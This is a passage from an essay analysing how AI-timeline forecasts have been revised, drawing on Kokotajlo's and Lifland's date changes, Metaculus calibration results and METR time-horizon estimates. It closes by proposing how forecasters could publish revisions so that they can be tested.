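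Forecasters can also share evidence deliberately. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) updated its estimates in January 2023 after members had discussed the same report over several weekly meetings. It had previously put the chance of AGI at 32 per cent within 20 years and 73 per cent by 2100, and its new estimates were a little higher. The group noted that nearly the same people took part both times, so a change in membership can't explain much of the difference. But members who think AI is important may have been more likely to take part.

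### Are the forecasters too slow?

Some people think forecasters keep moving their dates earlier because they never move them far enough. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that anyone who made a major update because of METR's report must have been wrong before it. If so, forecasters should now move their dates further than the report alone seems to justify.

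A large revision proves a mistake only if the information behind it was available earlier. The blogger has some evidence that it was. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 already included an estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The AI Futures Project made its previous forecasts in August, before that document existed. It could have revised them in late September but didn't, so this part of the information reached its forecasts about six weeks late.

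Kokotajlo's dates for AGI seem at first to support the idea that forecasters are slow to update. Including the revisions of August and November 2026, and excluding the times he kept the same date, he moved his date earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. Eight of the ten moves after the first were in the same direction as the move before, compared with about five expected if the order were random. Under random order, the chance of so few changes of direction is about 3 per cent by the runs test.

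That result is fragile. Kokotajlo's date went from "2030" in November 2025 to "December 2030" in January 2026, which may be the same forecast stated more precisely. Without that move, the chance rises to about 8 per cent. The same test on Lifland's dates gives about 22 per cent, and the two series share so much evidence that they hardly count as separate tests. The definitions also changed between some of Kokotajlo's early forecasts. A median date can move later just because time passes without the event happening, which makes a run of moves to later dates more likely.

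The reversals rule out the simplest account, in which forecasters started with dates that were far too late and have been moving slowly towards the right ones ever since. In 2025, forecasters moved their dates later. A reader who saw Kokotajlo move his date earlier four times, and so expected it to fall further from 2027, would have been wrong about his next four revisions, which were all to later dates. A reader who extended the 2025 trend would then have missed the shift in 2026 to much earlier dates. But the reversals don't show that these forecasters updated quickly, because a forecaster can be slow to update in both directions.

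It is also hard to know how far to extrapolate a revision. An and colleagues found that a change in economists' growth forecasts tended to be followed by another about 35 per cent as large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Another revision 35 per cent as large would move it to about 2026, which has almost ended. The blogger thinks the recent updates are in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent.

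The other explanation is that a few large surprises account for most of the movement. Before METR's report, even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. A sound model will produce surprises of that size about once in 25 forecasts. But a surprise like this should also make its authors doubt the model. Suppose they had been 90 per cent sure of it, and the alternative was a model that gave this result a 40 per cent chance. The alternative now has a probability of

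$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.04} \approx 53\%.$$

One surprise can justify a large change of method, even if forecasters hadn't ignored any evidence. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

When a forecast is this volatile, people can easily seem to have predicted its direction. After the Metaculus median for general AI fell sharply, one commentator claimed credit for predicting the change. Another replied that he gave an 80 per cent chance that the median would fall by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85 per cent chance that it would rise by five years. It then did both, going from 28 June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to 30 July 2043 that September, and later to 13 March 2038.

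A median forecast can shift by several years in either direction without any underlying trend. Suppose it moves at random and, after three years, is typically about six years from where it started. During that time, it has about an 80 per cent chance of falling five years below some earlier level, and the same chance of rising five years above one. Correctly predicting that timelines will shorten or lengthen "at some point" is therefore weak evidence of skill.

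### AI forecasts that have come due

Smaller AI questions have resolved, so we can compare those forecasts with outcomes. An early count covered all 259 AI questions on Metaculus and used the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. Seven of the 41 questions about dates had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast. But questions about the earliest events resolve first, and many of the other events were still years away, so we would expect this pattern even from perfect forecasts. The next table avoids this problem by including the questions that were still open.

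| Forecast chance that the event would have happened by the count | Questions | Events that had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

In the last three rows, the forecasts implied at least 5.75 events, but only four had happened. One of the open questions should perhaps have counted as a fifth, so the difference is small.

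Yes-or-no questions give a similar result. Of 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, forecasters expected about 17.5 to resolve yes, and 11 did. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be 2.5 per cent, but one burst of progress or one delay can affect many questions. The questions closed after a median of 77 days, so they are weak evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

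The forecasters had a different weakness on numerical questions, where they were far too confident. Of the 16 questions that had resolved, only two had outcomes between the forecasters' lower and upper quartiles, when about eight should have. There was no visible bias, since eight came out in the direction of faster or less safe progress and eight in the other direction.

We can't tell from these results whether early revisions predicted the final errors, because the count used only one forecast from each question. The AI Futures Project provides two rough, conflicting cases. In 2025 its forecasters moved their dates later, but progress in 2026 was faster than they expected, which may mean they had moved too far or in the wrong direction. In April and August 2026 they moved their dates earlier, and METR's report was another surprise pointing to earlier dates, which may mean they hadn't moved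 far enough.

*Checking in on AI-2027* found that essentially everything the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. The scenario was published in early April, so events predicted to take about five months took six. At that rate, a milestone two years away would arrive nearly five months late.

In a grading of its 2025 predictions published early in 2026, the group estimated that events had moved at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but this figure depended heavily on what the group counted. According to a discussion on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, the group put revenue at 80 per cent of its prediction but AI's speed-up of research at only 17 per cent. A commenter there added that revenue later rose above the prediction. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that, on METR's estimate, the AI-driven speed-up was five months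 ahead of the scenario. Part of this swing may reflect real acceleration, and part is probably due to the difficulty of measuring the speed-up. The grade has therefore been least stable for the speed-up, the measure that matters most for the scenario's later events.

Forecasts of METR's time horizon may be harder to grade in future. When the longest measured 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, one forecaster predicted a median of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately. That is a sensible forecast, but if it comes true, there will be no accurate measurement to compare it with. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more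 difficult.

### From benchmarks to general AI

Even if forecasters had underestimated AI on every benchmark so far, their dates for general AI wouldn't necessarily be too late. Benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can score, and AI may improve fastest on those tasks.

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected AI's time horizon on large programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long. If the horizon doubles every four months, that fivefold error equals about nine months of progress. But he thought the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. An AI with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks might then manage 200 hours on easily checked programming and only three to five hours on ordinary company work. A forecaster could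 greatly underestimate the horizon on easily checked programming while overestimating it on company work.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this gap undermines the most influential timelines. Using data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI, he argues that the tasks AI can handle at work are much shorter than the charts suggest. The length of OpenAI's internal research tasks that AI can complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicted. Redwood Research had earlier judged that the gap between company work and METR's tasks wasn't growing quickly, but Naam finds that it grows every month.

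Part of the disagreement is about which company to look at. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's report is about Anthropic, and the public can't see its most important evidence. Both sides could be right if AI has sped up research more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, or if AI is now progressing at different rates on well-specified tests and on ordinary work. Comparable data from both companies would help resolve the disagreement.

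The date when general AI arrives also depends on the slowest of the abilities its definition requires. If a definition requires five abilities, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that all five arrive by then is only 33 per cent. Forecasters could be too pessimistic about four of the five and still give a date that is too early if the fifth takes a decade longer than they expected.

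Small practical obstacles can cause errors in either direction too. Some Metaculus forecasts failed because nobody had tried the task, or because a team met the technical requirement but didn't submit the result to a journal. Another was wrong because Bitcoin miners were buying graphics chips and prices rose. Such obstacles can decide whether a benchmark is beaten this year, but they matter much less over ten years, because somebody will probably try in that time. But a question about general AI can lead to long arguments over whether the event has happened. Even simple questions can be resolved late. Someone who wrote many AI questions on Metaculus planned to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, and 18 months later he hadn't.

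### What forecasters would need to publish

For a proper test, forecasters would have to publish their full distribution each time, not just a single date. That distribution would have to include the probability that the event has already happened but nobody has recognised it. The calculation for weakly general AI would then give one expected drift instead of a range from zero to 27 months. Readers could also follow the probability of arrival before a fixed date, which doesn't drift on average if the forecasts are sound.

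The milestone's definition has to stay fixed as well. If a forecaster decides that a superhuman AI researcher is a more useful milestone than an automated coder, she can start a new series, but she should keep the old one going for a while so readers can compare the two. Old forecasts also need to remain available. The AI Futures Project keeps dated versions of some of its distributions online, but a live list such as Metaculus's shows only the newest figure unless somebody saves a copy.

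Forecasters should explain every update and give the dates when the evidence became public and when they first used it. This would help readers distinguish new evidence from old evidence used late. Redwood Research's account of the programming tasks is a good model because it includes what Greenblatt had expected, what he found and how large the difference was. Updates that leave a forecast unchanged are useful too, because without them readers can't tell whether a forecaster considered the news and kept the same forecast or hadn't had time to revisit it.

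Evidence and method need separate entries. Let $F(\text{method}, \text{evidence})$ be the forecast from a given combination. Then the total revision splits into

$$\underbrace{F(\text{old}, \text{new}) - F(\text{old}, \text{old})}_{\text{evidence}} + \underbrace{F(\text{new}, \text{new}) - F(\text{old}, \text{new})}_{\text{method}}.$$

The forecaster first runs the old method on the new evidence, then changes the method. Lifland and colleagues came close to this in November, when they kept their old model, filtered its results to match METR's estimate, and examined possible changes to the model separately. The shares of the revision attributed to evidence and to method can depend on the order of the steps, so it helps to also publish the new method's result on the old evidence.

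Even with perfect records, a test based on dates for general AI would need about 35 revisions, or nearly nine years of quarterly updates, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.46 between successive revisions. Forecasts of nearer events would give results sooner. Suppose a group published a dozen forecasts every quarter of quantities such as revenue, test scores and the share of research that AI performs, each a few months ahead and revised at least once. After a year, it would have nearly 50 errors to compare with revisions, although one surprise like METR's report could account for many of those errors.
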